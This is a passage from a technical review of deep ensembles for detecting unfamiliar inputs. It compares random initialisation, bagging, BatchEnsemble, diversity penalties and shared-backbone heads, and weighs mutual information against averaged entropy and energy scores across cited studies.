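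Fort and colleagues also varied the starting weights and the order of the training examples separately. Both add diversity, but the starting weights add more. Varying the order adds more diversity when training takes larger steps.

Engineers can also combine random initialisation with dropout or a similar method, by training several networks and sampling variants of each. Fort and colleagues found that this improved accuracy somewhat more than either method alone. But *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* found that large enough ensembles of ordinary networks consistently did better on in-distribution data than ensembles of approximate Bayesian networks. Monte Carlo dropout belongs to this second group.

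### What bagging costs a network

A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the training examples, so bagging has to lower the correlation between members' errors enough to make up for weaker members. Suppose four randomly initialised networks each have an error variance of 0.04, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The variance formula gives their average an error variance of 0.025. If bagging raises each network's variance to 0.05, the correlation has to fall to 0.33 for the average to match that.

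Without bagging, decision trees gain much less from averaging than networks do, because trees grown on the same data are nearly identical. Their correlation is close to 1, so averaging four of them leaves the variance at about 0.04. If bagging raises each tree's variance to 0.05, it breaks even when it lowers the correlation to 0.73. Bagging can also offset the added variance more easily in a large ensemble. With very many networks, the break-even correlation in the first example rises from 0.33 to 0.4.

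Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, tested this trade-off on image classifiers. Some of their ensembles varied only the starting weights, some used bootstrap samples with identical starting weights, and some varied both. The table shows the percentage of test images that each classified correctly:

| | One network | Random starts | Bagging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
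| CIFAR-10, 4 members | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 4 members | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, first design, 5 members | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, second design, 5 members | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Random initialisation alone did best in every comparison. The last column is the fairest test of bagging, because those networks had different initialisations as well as different data, and they still did worse by 2 to 5 percentage points. In one case the bagged ensemble did worse than a single network, although Lee and colleagues write that every ensemble improved on its base model.

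Bootstrap samples repeat some examples and omit others, and either could lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment with 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the total. Accuracy fell about as much as it had with bootstrap samples, so the missing examples cause most of the drop.

This suggests that bagging might help if the networks had as many distinct examples as usual. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested this in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* and found that, even after adjusting for the number of distinct examples, bootstrapped networks were no better than simpler ensembles. Bagging does harm because each network misses some of the data, and it seems to add little benefit because random initialisation already supplies most of the useful diversity.

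Lee and colleagues measured only accuracy. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested detection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble*. They trained three networks on separate random samples of 80% of CIFAR-10 and scored each image by its distance to the nearest training images, using the features the networks had learned. The AUROC, averaged over five OOD datasets, was 0.855, compared with 0.946 for three networks trained on all the data and 0.942 for one such network.

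Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller training sets. It is surprisingly large for losing a fifth of the data, so other differences in training may have contributed. The networks' features were also hardly more varied than those of networks that differed only in their starting weights, scoring 0.834 rather than 0.868 on a similarity index from 0 to 1.

### When resampling should help

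Dwaracherla and colleagues object that Nixon and colleagues used small ensembles and data with little noise, and judged the predictions one at a time. Their own study also gives each member a prior function, a fixed random network whose output is added to that of a trained network. Training pushes the trained network to cancel the fixed one where there are data, but does not push it to do so elsewhere, so the members differ there.

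The ensembles were judged mainly by their joint predictions, meaning predictions of several labels at once, which reveal disagreement between members that single predictions hide. Suppose the two members of one ensemble give a fault probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, while the members of another both give 0.5. Both ensembles predict a fault with probability 0.5. But if two labels for the same input are drawn independently from one randomly chosen member, they match with probability 0.82 in the first ensemble and 0.5 in the second.

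For linear regression, Dwaracherla and colleagues could calculate how close an ensemble comes to the exact Bayesian posterior. Here "bootstrapping" means adding random noise to each member's training targets, in proportion to the noise already in the data. With both bootstrapping and prior functions, a very large ensemble can match the posterior exactly. With prior functions alone, an ensemble whose average is correct still has an expected error (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) of at least

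$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\frac{1+T\bar\gamma}{1+T\gamma_i},$$

where $T$ is the number of examples, $\gamma_i$ is the ratio of signal to noise in the $i$-th of $d$ directions among the inputs, and $\bar\gamma$ is the average ratio. If there are 100 examples and two directions, both with a ratio of 1, the bound is zero. If the ratios are 1.9 and 0.1, it is 0.79. Bootstrapping therefore helps when some parts of the data are much noisier than others.

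Experiments with neural networks gave similar results. On ordinary CIFAR-10 data, bootstrapping did not improve on well-tuned prior functions, and giving each member a random half of the images made predictions worse. The researchers then mislabelled a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes, so that some classes were noisier than others. On this data, bootstrapping improved the joint predictions when it withheld only 10% or 25% of the images from each member. Withholding 10% also improved the single predictions.

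A factory could have the same problem if technicians often mislabel one kind of fault. But the extra disagreement would then appear on familiar inputs with unreliable labels. That could help an engineer decide where to collect more data, though it could also cause false alarms in a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Dwaracherla and colleagues' main experiments do not test OOD detection.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much disagreement comes from the data and how much from the random starts and data order, which they call the seeds. They made several resampled versions of a dataset and trained several networks with different seeds on each. The total disagreement, measured by mutual information, then splits into two parts:

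- The resampling part is the entropy of the overall average prediction minus the average entropy of each dataset's mean prediction.
- The seed part is the average entropy of each dataset's mean prediction minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions.

Suppose two networks trained on dataset A put the probability of a fault at 0.1 and 0.5, and two trained on dataset B put it at 0.5 and 0.9. The means are 0.3 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.5 overall. The entropy is 1 bit for the overall mean, 0.881 bits for each dataset's mean, and 0.734 bits on average for the four individual predictions. The resampling part is therefore 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits and the seed part is 0.881 − 0.734 = 0.147 bits, so resampling adds about 0.8 times as much as the seeds.

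In real tests it added less. The second column of this table shows the typical size of the resampling part relative to the seed part. The third shows how well an ordinary deep ensemble's disagreement ranked the inputs compared with the seed part, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| | Resampling relative to seeds | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.87 |
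| News articles | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.91 |

Even these figures may overstate the effect of resampling. Averaging a few networks leaves some random variation from their seeds, and the calculation counts what remains as an effect of the data. If every dataset has its own seeds, this remaining variation alone would produce a ratio of roughly 0.1 with ten networks per dataset (as for CIFAR-10) and 0.25 with four (as for ImageNet).

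The ratio was highest for the skin-lesion data, which had only 900 training images. The networks were small and used features from a larger pretrained network. This setup is closer to many engineering problems than ImageNet is, and the result suggests that resampling matters more when data are scarce, although losing a third of the examples also does the most damage then.

Jain and Bates avoided this loss by giving every example a random positive weight instead of dropping some. An engineer adding resampling to a deep ensemble should probably do the same, or drop only about 10% of the examples. Resampling is most promising for models that random starts change little, such as trees and linear models, and for datasets where noise varies a lot. Even then, it may not improve detection, as the intensive-care tests described earlier showed.

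### Dropout, BatchEnsemble and separate networks

Training separate networks takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for less demanding substitutes. BatchEnsemble stores one shared table of weights for each layer and two short lists of numbers, $r_k$ and $s_k$, for each member $k$. Member $k$ multiplies the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ by $r_{k,i}\,s_{k,j}$. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Five separate networks need five times as many, while five BatchEnsemble members need only 5,120 extra numbers, or about 2% more.

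In January 2026, Zamyatin and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble with a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble. All used the same ResNet-18 design and trained on CIFAR-10 for 75 passes through the data, with pictures of house numbers as the OOD inputs. The results are averages over five repetitions, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | AUROC | FPR95 | Disagreement on OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
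| One network | 0.893 ± 0.024 | 31.8% ± 7.1 | None |
| Dropout | 0.884 ± 0.009 | 32.4% ± 1.9 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.888 ± 0.020 | 29.7% ± 6.1 | 0.010 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.924 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 2.4 | 0.277 |

The deep ensemble was best on both measures. The intervals for dropout, BatchEnsemble and the single network overlap, so there is no clear evidence that either method detected OOD images better than the single network. Dropout did make the probabilities more accurate on familiar images.

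BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, four members had almost identical weights and predictions. Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations open to separate networks. This proof is weaker evidence than the measurements, because even a tiny part can include very different functions.

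Earlier work reported better results for BatchEnsemble, using wider and deeper networks trained for much longer. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of that improvement came from the larger networks. Their comparison did not include bagging.

### Why encouraging diversity harms large networks

Instead of hoping that random choices make members differ, one can train them to differ. Abe and colleagues did this with 574 ensembles, most of them with four members. Four of the network designs were large, such as ResNet-18, and two were small. The members of each ensemble trained together, with a loss that rewarded or penalised differences between their predictions. One version was

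$$L = L_{\text{ens}} + (1+\gamma)\,D,$$

where $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of the averaged prediction and $D$, the diversity, is the members' average loss minus $L_{\text{ens}}$. When $\gamma = 0$, this is just the members' average loss, as in an ordinary deep ensemble. A negative $\gamma$ encourages diversity and a positive one discourages it.

Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks fell from 71.5% to 71.1% with moderate encouragement and to 70.2% with strong encouragement. Discouraging diversity harmed more than half of the small-network ensembles but left 74% of the large-network ones as good or better.

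Abe and colleagues attribute the contrast to how often the members are already right. Suppose four large networks all give the correct class a probability of 0.99, so the ensemble's cross-entropy loss is 0.010. They can differ substantially only if some become less accurate. If one drops to 0.59, the diversity rises from 0 to 0.023, but the members' average loss rises from 0.010 to 0.139, so the ensemble's loss rises to 0.117.

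Small networks and shallow trees more often make low-confidence predictions. If two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.3, moving one to 0.1 and the other to 0.5 leaves the average at 0.3, so the disagreement doesn't hurt the ensemble. Differences between members can also cancel out their errors.

Ideally, training would make ensemble members differ only where the ensemble would otherwise be wrong. Abe and colleagues tested whether this happens by looking at the images on which the members had become most diverse, and found that an ordinary ensemble classified most of them correctly. They saw a similar effect in random forests, where restricting the features also changes predictions that would otherwise have been right. Forests still benefit because individual trees make enough errors that cancelling them out outweighs this harm.

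Two further tests support the explanation. Ensembles of large networks can still benefit from diversity when they predict a number instead of a class, because one member's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. Training that discourages extreme confidence also reduces the harm diversity does to large classifiers.

An ensemble can gain diversity without losing member accuracy if it combines networks with different designs but similar accuracy. Abe and colleagues studied this by forming more than 1,000 ensembles from a pool of trained networks. At a given level of member accuracy, mixing designs helped slightly. Choosing better networks helped much more, even though the best networks made very similar predictions. With decision trees, by contrast, the best ensembles were the most diverse.

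These results cover accuracy and the quality of predicted probabilities, including on images that differ somewhat from the training data, but not OOD detection. An ensemble could become less accurate and still detect OOD inputs better if its members disagreed mainly on those inputs. However, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* reports that diversity, however measured, does not meaningfully help deep ensembles detect OOD inputs.

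Jin and colleagues tested fault classifiers much smaller than ResNet-18. Abe and colleagues found the same contrast between small and large networks on tabular data, with medium-sized networks in between. Whether an engineer should encourage diversity may therefore depend on the size of the network, even for sensor readings.

### Training members to use different features

Saliency diversification aims to vary what members look at instead of what they predict. A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affect a network's output. Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, added a penalty to the training loss for members with similar maps:

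1. For each image, compute every member's saliency map for the correct class.
2. Measure the cosine similarity of each pair of maps, which is 1 if they highlight the same regions in the same proportions and 0 if they do not overlap.
3. Average these similarities, multiply by a small constant and add the result to the members' average classification loss.

Like feature bagging, this pushes members to rely on different parts of the input, but every member still receives the whole image and can use any region of it.

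Dereka and colleagues compared five networks trained this way with an ordinary deep ensemble and with ADP, a method that makes the members' predictions more diverse. These are the AUROCs:

| Familiar data | OOD data | Deep ensemble | ADP | Saliency diversification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.911 | 0.908 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.936 | 0.935 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.826 | 0.830 | 0.837 |
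| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.750 | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.860 |

The improvements are mostly one or two percentage points, but larger for far-OOD inputs on ImageNet. They did not come from more varied predictions on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between members was 59.3% with saliency diversification and 58.9% in the ordinary ensemble, a difference within random variation.

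ADP trains the ensemble's members to make different predictions. On ImageNet it made their predictions much more diverse, but their average error rose from 25.4% to 34.6%. The ensemble's error and its detection of OOD images hardly changed. Saliency diversification left the members' average error at 25.4%.

Dereka and colleagues also propose a new way to score images, based on the average of the networks' outputs before they are converted to probabilities. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the score rather than the training.

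### Training members on different tasks

Xu and colleagues go further and give each member a different training task. They argue that random starts provide too little diversity, which seems to contradict Fort and colleagues. They reordered the units of two separately trained classifiers to match, and could then move between the two sets of weights with little increase in loss. A linear formula also turned one network's features into a close match for the other's.

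Both findings can be true. Fort and colleagues compared the classes that networks chose, and two networks with very similar features can still choose different classes for difficult images. Xu and colleagues compared the features, which matter more for a detector that measures distances between them.

Their Multi-Comprehension Ensemble has three members. One learns to classify images in the usual way. A second uses SimCLR, which ignores the labels and learns to recognise that two altered copies of an image belong together. The third uses SupCon, which learns to place images of the same class close together. The detector scores images by nearest-neighbour distance in the combined features. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10, with FPR95 as the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts:

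| | AUROC, five OOD datasets | AUROC, CIFAR-100 as OOD | FPR95, CIFAR-100 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary classifier | 0.942 | 0.887 | 56.8% |
| Three ordinary classifiers | 0.946 | 0.892 | 53.4% |
| One SupCon network | 0.979 | 0.926 | 37.4% |
| Three SupCon networks | 0.981 | 0.925 | 36.7% |
| One of each task | 0.987 | 0.945 | 23.4% |

Mixing the tasks gave the best results, but most of the improvement over ordinary classifiers comes from the SupCon task, since one SupCon network easily beat three ordinary classifiers. For an engineer who can make only one change, changing the task is a better choice than adding ensemble members.

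Xu and colleagues also tested pairs of networks to separate the effect of diversity from that of SupCon. A pair with one ordinary classifier and one SupCon network had an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.971 for two SupCon networks, so replacing a SupCon network with a weaker but different one seems to have helped. However, the two SupCon networks also did worse than one SupCon network alone, which suggests that results vary by about as much as the gap between the two pairs.

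A single network trained to imitate the mixed ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.981. Because it has no members that could disagree, it must have learned better features or predictions from the ensemble.

### Members that share a backbone

Many engineers now start from a large pretrained network, the backbone, and train only a small final part, the head. They can build an ensemble with little extra compute by attaching several heads to one backbone, because the backbone processes each input only once.

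Lee and colleagues had already tried sharing some layers between networks. In one ImageNet design, ensembles whose networks shared their first few layers were more accurate than ensembles of separate networks (65.7% against 64.1%). In the other, accuracy fell from 59.5% with separate networks to 55.3% when the networks shared all five convolutional layers, which was worse than a single network. Lee and colleagues measured only accuracy.

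Random initialisation loses most of its effect when the backbone is frozen. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, trained 32 linear heads on the same features, and the heads became almost identical. The usual classification loss for a linear head, like the loss in linear regression, has no separate basins, so training draws every head towards the same predictions. The paper attributes this kind of collapse to training signals that members share through the backbone, but that cannot be the cause here because a frozen backbone does not learn.

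One remedy is a penalty that makes the heads' weights perpendicular to each other. Gillis and colleagues tested it with five classes of CIFAR-10 as familiar data, the other five as near-OOD inputs and pictures of house numbers as far-OOD inputs. These are the AUROCs for two backbones, with mutual information as the score:

| | Small backbone, near | Small backbone, far | Stronger backbone, near | Stronger backbone, far |
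|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts only | 0.646 | 0.697 | 0.746 | 0.845 |
| Perpendicular weights | 0.656 | 0.685 | 0.771 | 0.869 |

The penalty raised the diversity of the weights from about 0.04 to above 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet detection changed little. Perpendicular weights do not guarantee different outputs. If two features always have nearly the same value, one head can use the first and another the second, which makes their weights perpendicular but their outputs almost equal.

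Gillis and colleagues therefore penalise correlation between the members' activations instead. Each head first computes a short list of numbers from the shared features and then classifies the input from that list. For a batch of $N$ inputs, let $Z$ be a table with one row per input and one column for each number from each head, after subtracting the column averages. With $K$ heads and $D$ numbers per head, the penalty is

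$$\frac{1}{KD}\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}Z^{\top}Z - I \right\rVert^2,$$

where $I$ is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is zero only if every column has a variance of 1 and no two columns are correlated.

On the small backbone, this raised the variance of the heads' predictions on familiar images from 0.00005 with perpendicular weights to 0.0093. The variance for a deep ensemble of ten networks was 0.0221. With a frozen ResNet-18, the AUROC rose from 0.843 to 0.858 for near-OOD images and from 0.892 to 0.912 for far-OOD ones. With a stronger backbone, it rose from 0.922 to 0.946 for far-OOD images but hardly changed for near-OOD ones. Heads with the extra layer but no penalty did much worse on ResNet-18, at 0.725 and 0.758, so the extra layer does not explain the improvement.

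The choice of backbone mattered more than the penalty. In the table above, replacing the small backbone with the stronger one raised the far-OOD AUROC of the ordinary heads by 0.148, even though those heads stayed nearly identical to each other.

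## Should the detector score disagreement or the average?

For an ordinary ensemble of classifiers, the average is usually the better score. Disagreement adds little to a detector that already uses the members' average uncertainty, and on its own it can do worse than a single network. It is more useful when members make confident predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and it can beat the average if the members were trained to disagree on such inputs.

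### What the average already contains

Averaging the members' probabilities does not remove their disagreement from the score. Let $p_{k,c}$ be the probability that member $k$ gives to class $c$, and let $\bar p_c$ be the average over all $K$ members. The entropy of the averaged prediction, or ensemble entropy, is

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sum_c p_{k,c}\ln\bar p_c.$$

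Replacing $\ln \bar p_c$ with $\ln p_{k,c} - \ln(p_{k,c}/\bar p_c)$ splits this into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sum_c p_{k,c}\ln\frac{p_{k,c}}{\bar p_c}}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

The average entropy measures how uncertain the individual members are. The mutual information measures how far their predictions are from their average, so it is zero if all members agree and positive otherwise.

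With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats. These are the values for three ensembles of two members, where each member gives a probability of a fault:

| Members' outputs | Ensemble entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two ensembles have the same averaged prediction, so any score computed from that prediction is the same for both. Average entropy ranks the second case as more suspicious, and mutual information ranks the first higher. Mutual information is the better score if unfamiliar inputs lead members to make confident but conflicting predictions, while average entropy is better if those inputs make every member's prediction uncertain.

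Uncertain members also cannot disagree as much. With $C$ classes, the ensemble entropy is at most $\ln C$, so the mutual information is at most $\ln C$ minus the members' average entropy. For two classes, an average entropy of 0.6 nats limits the mutual information to 0.093 nats, a quarter of the value in the first row.

### A test on nine sets of unfamiliar images

Xia and Bouganis compared these scores on photographs. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 of the ImageNet classes, changing only the random seed. The nine OOD datasets included objects from similar classes, nature photographs, textures, medical images and random noise.

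They also tested a score called energy, which uses the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. If $v_c$ is the output for class $c$, the energy is

$$E(x) = -\ln\sum_c e^{v_c}.$$

Energy is high when no class has a large output. Suppose a network with two classes gives outputs of 8 and 2 for one image and 2 and −4 for another. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the outputs, which is 6 in both cases, so both images get a top probability of 0.998 and the same entropy. Their energies are −8.0 and −2.0, so the second image ranks as less familiar by energy.

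These are the averages over the nine OOD datasets:

| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| One network: entropy | 0.860 | 62.1% |
| One network: energy | 0.886 | 47.7% |
| Five networks: mutual information | 0.835 | 78.8% |
| Five networks: ensemble entropy | 0.882 | 58.0% |
| Five networks: average entropy | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Five networks: average energy | 0.902 | 43.4% |

Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network, although it needed five times as much computation. Its FPR@95 was 30 to 40 percentage points higher on some datasets. For nature photographs, for example, it was 90.1%, compared with 59.2% for a single network's entropy.

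The choice of score mattered more than the number of networks. Switching a single network from entropy to energy lowered the FPR@95 by 14 percentage points, while averaging five networks lowered it by less than 5 points with either score. But on the OOD images from classes similar to the familiar ones, average energy had a lower AUROC than average entropy (0.78 compared with 0.80), and every score had an FPR@95 above 80%.

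Xia and Bouganis attribute the failure of mutual information to members that were all uncertain about the OOD images. With 200 classes, such members could still disagree. If two members each spread their probability evenly over ten classes, and the two sets of classes do not overlap, the mutual information is 0.693 nats. If the two sets are identical, it is zero. In practice, the networks mostly seem to have spread their probability over the same classes.

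The ensemble's size also limits mutual information. A member's probability for a class can be at most $K$ times the average, so mutual information cannot exceed $\ln K$, or 1.61 nats for five members. Average entropy can reach $\ln 200$, or 5.30 nats. This difference helps explain why average entropy varied much more and largely determined the ensemble entropy.

The one exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information was the best score of all. The creators of this dataset selected OOD images that a trained network had classified confidently. Xia and Bouganis suggest that their own networks were also more confident about these images, which gave the networks more room to disagree. They point to a similar result in machine translation, where a model sometimes confidently copies an unfamiliar sentence instead of translating it, and measures of disagreement can detect this kind of overconfidence.

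### Why averaging the scores can help

Xia and Bouganis attribute the advantage of deep ensembles to the averaging argument, in which members make different detection errors that partly cancel. To support this, they treat each member's score as a probability that the input is OOD. If $q_k$ is the probability that member $k$ gives to the correct answer, then

$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k q_k\right) \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\left(-\ln q_k\right).$$

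The left side is the log loss of the averaged detector, and the right side is the average log loss of its members. The inequality holds because $-\ln q$ is convex.

However, the inequality limits only log loss, which depends on the probabilities themselves. AUROC and FPR@95 depend on how the detector ranks the inputs, and averaging can make the ranking worse. Suppose three members give these scores to one OOD input and one normal input:

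| | Member A | Member B | Member C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD input | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Normal input | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Averaging improves the log loss from 1.05 to 0.88, as the inequality requires. But members A and B rank the two inputs correctly, while the ensemble mean does not. The members' AUROCs are 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.67, and the ensemble mean's AUROC is 0.

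The experiment is the better evidence for the averaging argument. Averaging improved the mean AUROC and FPR@95 for both entropy and energy, and neither average includes any measure of disagreement. If diversity helped these two scores, it did so by making the average more accurate.

### Does disagreement add anything to the average?

A detector could use both disagreement and the average. Disagreement would be worth including if it were higher for OOD inputs than for familiar inputs with the same average uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe et al., 2022) tests this directly.

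Abe and colleagues mainly used variance to measure disagreement. For a prediction $p$, they defined uncertainty as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, which splits in the same way as entropy:

$$U(\bar p) = \text{average } U(p_k) + \text{variance},$$

where the variance is summed over the classes. For two members at 0.9 and 0.1, this is 0.50 = 0.18 + 0.32. For two members at 0.5, it is 0.50 = 0.50 + 0.

One study tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Variance was higher on the OOD images, as expected if disagreement helps detect them. But it was nearly the same for familiar and OOD images with the same average uncertainty. The remaining differences were at most a few percentage points or were not statistically significant.

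This matters for any detector that combines the two measures. Let $u$ be the average uncertainty and $v$ the disagreement. The best possible detector ranks inputs by how much more probable their scores are under the OOD distribution than under the familiar one:

$$\frac{P(u,v\mid\text{OOD})}{P(u,v\mid\text{familiar})} = \frac{P(u\mid\text{OOD})}{P(u\mid\text{familiar})}\times\frac{P(v\mid u,\text{OOD})}{P(v\mid u,\text{familiar})}.$$

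If disagreement has the same distribution for both kinds of input at every level of average uncertainty, the last fraction is always 1, and the detector gains nothing by using $v$.

In the same test, by contrast, the variance of a Gaussian process was much higher away from the training data, even for inputs with the same noise level. Disagreement can therefore add information in principle, but the members of a deep ensemble did not behave like draws from an exact Bayesian model.

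Abe and colleagues suggest that disagreement shows where a larger network would do better. An ensemble of four small networks reduced the squared error on largely the same images as one larger network did. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected set of similar photographs. An image that causes disagreement may therefore just be hard for a small network, whether or not it is familiar.

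This evidence is limited to covariate shift, because all the OOD datasets contained the same classes as the training data. Xia and Bouganis tested new classes and found much the same pattern, except that disagreement was slightly higher for textures than for familiar images with the same average entropy. On the textures dataset, ensemble entropy worked better than average entropy.

The evidence on dropout is also limited. Abe and colleagues report that their conclusions extend to dropout ensembles, but the experiment they describe for those ensembles measures robustness. Dropout ensembles performed no better on shifted data than their performance on familiar data would predict. This result is weaker evidence about disagreement as a detection score than the comparison at equal average uncertainty.

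The experiments cover only neural networks. Abe and colleagues expect many of their results to depend on the networks' large capacity, so the results may not hold for random forests or other ensembles of weak models.

### A theorem in favour of the mean

In an August 2020 study, Jin and colleagues compared the mean and the variance as ways to find missed faults, and gave a mathematical argument for the mean.

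They assume that the members' outputs for each reading follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, have the same sum $c$ for every reading. A more severe fault has a larger $\alpha$, and so a higher mean $\mu = \alpha/c$. The variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{1+c}.$$

Now take two readings with means $\mu_1 < \mu_2 \le 0.5$. The gap between their means is $\mu_2-\mu_1$, and the gap between their variances is

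$$\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2 = (\mu_2-\mu_1)\,\frac{1-\mu_1-\mu_2}{1+c}.$$

The fraction is less than 1, so the gap in the mean is always larger. Jin and colleagues also show that the probability of misranking the two readings has an upper bound proportional to $1/(K\Delta^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap. They conclude that the mean is the more reliable score.

The inequality is correct, but it compares quantities on different scales. If $c=4$ and the means are 0.2 and 0.4, the means differ by 0.2 and the variances by 0.016. Multiplying every variance by 100 raises the second difference to 1.6 and reverses the inequality, but it does not change the ranking of the readings, the AUROC, or the false positive rate at any corresponding threshold. The upper limit does not solve this problem because it does not account for the random variation in each score, which also grows when the score is multiplied.

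A fair comparison divides each gap by that random variation. With ten members in this example, the gap in the mean is 2.2 standard deviations and the gap in the variance is about 0.6. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the mean puts the two readings in the wrong order about 1% of the time and the variance about a quarter of the time. The mean is better here, but only because ten members give a more precise estimate of the mean than of the variance.

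Assuming a constant $c$ is a more serious problem. It makes the variance a function of the mean, so disagreement cannot contain any information that the mean lacks. Jin and colleagues derive that the two scores rank readings identically in an infinitely large ensemble. We therefore cannot use the theorem to judge whether disagreement would be useful for real members.

Suppose instead that $c$ is 10 for a familiar reading and 1 for an unfamiliar one, and both have a mean of 0.2. The variances are then 0.015 and 0.080, so only the variance can separate the two readings. The disagreement argument describes this situation. It might also explain why variance found more missed faults than the mean when Tan and colleagues tested entirely new kinds of fault, although nobody has checked this.

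The experiments described earlier, in which the mean found more missed faults than the variance, are better evidence than the theorem. Sending the expert every reading that either score selected was hardly better than using the mean alone, even though the expert had to check more readings. The mean therefore found most of the missed faults that the variance found.

### The case for mutual information

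The main theoretical argument for mutual information is that it separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, object that ensemble entropy mixes the two and recommend mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

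Suppose two familiar faults produce almost the same readings. Every good classifier in the ensemble then gives each fault a probability of about 0.5. Entropy is high even though the input is familiar, while mutual information is close to zero because the members agree. If such inputs are common, scoring by entropy would cause false alarms that mutual information could avoid.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training* (Everett, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) says that Smith and Gal's experiments showed mutual information to be vastly better than entropy for OOD detection. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) repeats the claim but credits it to Everett and colleagues, whose own experiments do not compare the two scores.

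Smith and Gal mainly studied adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a network. Networks often classify such images confidently, and mutual information also did well on ImageNet-O under the same condition. The apparent conflict with Xia and Bouganis may therefore be partly due to different kinds of input.

Everett and colleagues combined separate networks with dropout. Each ensemble had five networks and ran each one with ten dropout masks, which gave 50 predictions per image. They measured detection only at false positive rates below 1%, since many users would not tolerate more false alarms. Their measure is the AUROC for this range, rescaled so that 0.5 is still chance and 1 is perfect:

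| Familiar data | OOD data | Highest class probability | Mutual information, ordinary training | Mutual information, special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Everyday objects | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

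With ordinary training, mutual information beat the highest class probability in all ten of their tests. But they did not test average entropy on the same 50 predictions, so the results do not show that disagreement is better than the average. Some results were also poor in absolute terms. For example, an ensemble trained on handwritten digits barely detected random noise at these strict thresholds.

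Dropout made a large difference to the disagreement score. Everett and colleagues tested the same five networks with and without dropout at prediction time. Without dropout, the score was between 0.50 and 0.58 in seven of eight tests. With dropout, it rose from 0.55 to 0.65 for clothing and from 0.51 to 0.71 for CIFAR-10 images. The researchers suspect that five predictions represent the range of plausible networks too crudely. Dropout gives ten predictions per network, and the resulting fifty allow a finer measurement, although the ten from each network are closely related.

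The special training in the last column increases disagreement near the edge of the familiar data. For each batch of images, it works as follows:

1. Compute the mutual information for each training image.
2. Change every pixel by a small random amount $\epsilon$, the same for the whole image, in the direction that lowers the mutual information.
3. Train the networks to classify the original images correctly and to disagree more about the altered images, in proportion to $\epsilon$.

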